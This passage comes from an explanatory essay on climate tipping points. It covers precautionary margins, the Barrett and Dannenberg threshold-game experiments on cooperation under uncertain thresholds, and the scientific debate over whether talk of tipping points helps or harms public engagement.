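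The reply is fair, but it changes the justification for the numbers. Hysteresis is a good reason to set the limit for ice sheets at the safe end of the range. For a process without a threshold, the limit is a judgement about how much damage is acceptable, and people could defend a higher or lower one. Global limits can also miss local thresholds. The original boundary for phosphorus was set to keep the deep ocean from losing its oxygen. When Carpenter and Elena Bennett considered lakes and rivers instead, in 2011, they found that the world had already passed the safe limit.

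Climate scientists have proposed another kind of margin, based on past temperatures, that does not require knowing where the threshold is. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Push for More Ambitious Climate Targets* quotes the reef scientist Melanie McField, who calls one degree of warming "a temperature that is safe" because global temperature has rarely, if ever, moved more than a degree either way in the past 12,000 years. The Ecologist reports that a recent review also recommends cooling to about 1 °C in the long term. But the planet has already warmed past that level, and a system that has tipped in the meantime may not recover if the temperature returns to 1 °C.

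Rules that name a threshold seem to help managers. Harper and colleagues cite research finding that strategies work better when they explicitly avoid possible tipping points. Part of the difference could be that managers who know of a threshold also have better data.

### Games with a threshold

Even if everyone agrees on a margin, they may not keep to it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 400 students in Magdeburg played a game for real money in groups of ten. The game did not mention climate change.

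Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The players first made nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of their own contributions, then chose in private how much to give.

When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, the obvious plan was for everyone to give 15, which would leave each player with €32.50, including €20 that nobody could spend on chips. If one player gave nothing while the others gave 15, the group would miss the threshold and that player would finish with only €22.75.

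In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after the players had chosen how many to give. The group did best by giving 200, the safe end of the range, which left each player with €30. But if the others gave their full 20 chips, a player who bought only the ten cheap ones would finish with about €38 on average. Every player had the same incentive to give less, but if everyone gave nothing, each would finish with €16.

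With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that did not know whether the loss would be €10, €20 or something in between. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than promised. With an uncertain threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen were certain to, and the other four had at most a 20% chance of escaping. These 20 groups proposed higher targets than the groups with a known threshold, around 166 chips, but gave about 80.

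Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, had predicted this pattern. The reason lies in what an expensive chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/W. It also pays its buyer €0.05. It is worth its price of €1 only if

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that W must be at most 15.8 chips. In the 2014 study, Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups for each.

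| Where the threshold could be | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of success. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group failed. The first and last rows have the same results as the 2012 experiment, apparently because they are the same groups, so they do not independently confirm those results.

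In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, but groups generally did worse when it was uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of such games, reports that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

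These results leave the precautionary argument intact as advice to a group, because the best plan was always to contribute enough to reach the safe end of the range. But they show why a group can agree with the argument and still not follow it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries could likewise recognise 350 parts per million as the best limit, propose a weaker target, pledge too little to meet even that target, and end up above 550.

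It is uncertain how far this applies to governments. The students were equally rich, chose their contributions only once and faced equal losses. Countries negotiate for decades, differ greatly in wealth and can punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg see punishment as the solution. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was in a country's interest whatever the threshold was. They also mention a treaty on oil pollution from tankers. Its technical standards became more attractive as more countries adopted them.

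Better science could help too, but it would have to narrow the range a great deal. In the game, the line was at a range about a tenth as wide as the threshold's value, but the range for the Atlantic circulation is wider than its central estimate of 4 °C. The comparison is loose because the width that matters depends on the costs and losses in each case.

### Should scientists talk about tipping points?

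If a sharp threshold helps people cooperate, climate negotiators have a motive to present one. Barrett and Dannenberg think this may be why negotiators wanted "science" to determine their limit of 2 °C. Kopp and colleagues think presenting such a precise threshold does harm. They cite interviews and surveys from 2017 suggesting that many participants in international climate negotiations confused politically agreed temperature targets with tipping points. If people expect a catastrophe at 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens, scientists may lose credibility. Some people may instead decide it is too late to do anything.

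Kopp and colleagues also object to the term "tipping point". It came from Morton Grodzins's and Thomas Schelling's work on white residents leaving American neighbourhoods as Black residents moved in, and reached a wide public through Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* (2000). Climate scientists then adopted it, partly to convey urgency. More than 2,200 papers now use the idea, on subjects as different as ocean currents and food waste, and Kopp and colleagues doubt that one concept can explain them all.

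Critics argue that urgency alone does not lead to action. Governments tend to change policy after visible events such as floods and heatwaves, but few people would notice an ice sheet passing its threshold. Nobody will ever announce that "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing", as Kopp put it in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*.

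In the same article, Lenton replied that tipping points are real and well established. He said the critique could leave readers thinking they don't exist, and that it misrepresented efforts to clarify the term. Abrams and colleagues, who include Lenton, concede that people have stretched the concept too far. They propose limiting the term to changes with a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence.

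Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on motivation, and cite two studies. In a survey of the British public, people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and were more doubtful that society would respond to them effectively. The survey doesn't show that hearing about tipping points caused the doubt. In an experiment, researchers randomly gave people a prediction of steady climate change, a prediction with a tipping point, or no information. The two predictions produced no significant difference in how controllable people thought climate change was, or in their beliefs about what action could achieve. This result counts against both the hope that hearing about tipping points motivates people and the fear that it discourages them.

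The threshold games give some support to Lenton's side, since players cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. But the players knew the rules exactly and could lose real money within the hour. Members of the public first have to learn what a tipping point is, and Milkoreit, Boettcher and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge co-production and science-policy engagement*, warn that this difficulty could impede public engagement.

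Another objection is that the debate makes no difference to policy. Metamodel's *Can we predict global climate tipping points?* argues that cutting carbon emissions as quickly as possible is the way both to avoid tipping and to limit steady warming. That is true of the direction of policy, but hysteresis also affects the choice of whether to let warming overshoot a target and cool the planet later. If all the damage were gradual and reversible, an overshoot would do harm only while it lasted. If ice sheets and ocean currents recover only at temperatures far below those at which they collapse, the harm could continue after the planet had cooled.

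Börner and Dijkstra worry that research on tipping points could decline as catastrophe theory did. This earlier mathematics of sudden change became fashionable in the 1970s in subjects from biology to linguistics and then declined, arguably because people applied it loosely and could not test it. To avoid this, they want researchers to test whether a record departs from a simple proportional response and whether a known feedback explains the departure.

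Kopp and colleagues would prefer that scientists talk to the public about "potential surprises" and state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. This would improve the precautionary argument, because abruptness makes a change harder to adapt to, while only irreversibility or slow recovery supports a wide margin. The two camps are closer on this than their papers' titles suggest. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice would not be a tipping point under the test that Abrams and colleagues propose, because the ice returns when the planet cools, and Kopp and colleagues also leave it out.
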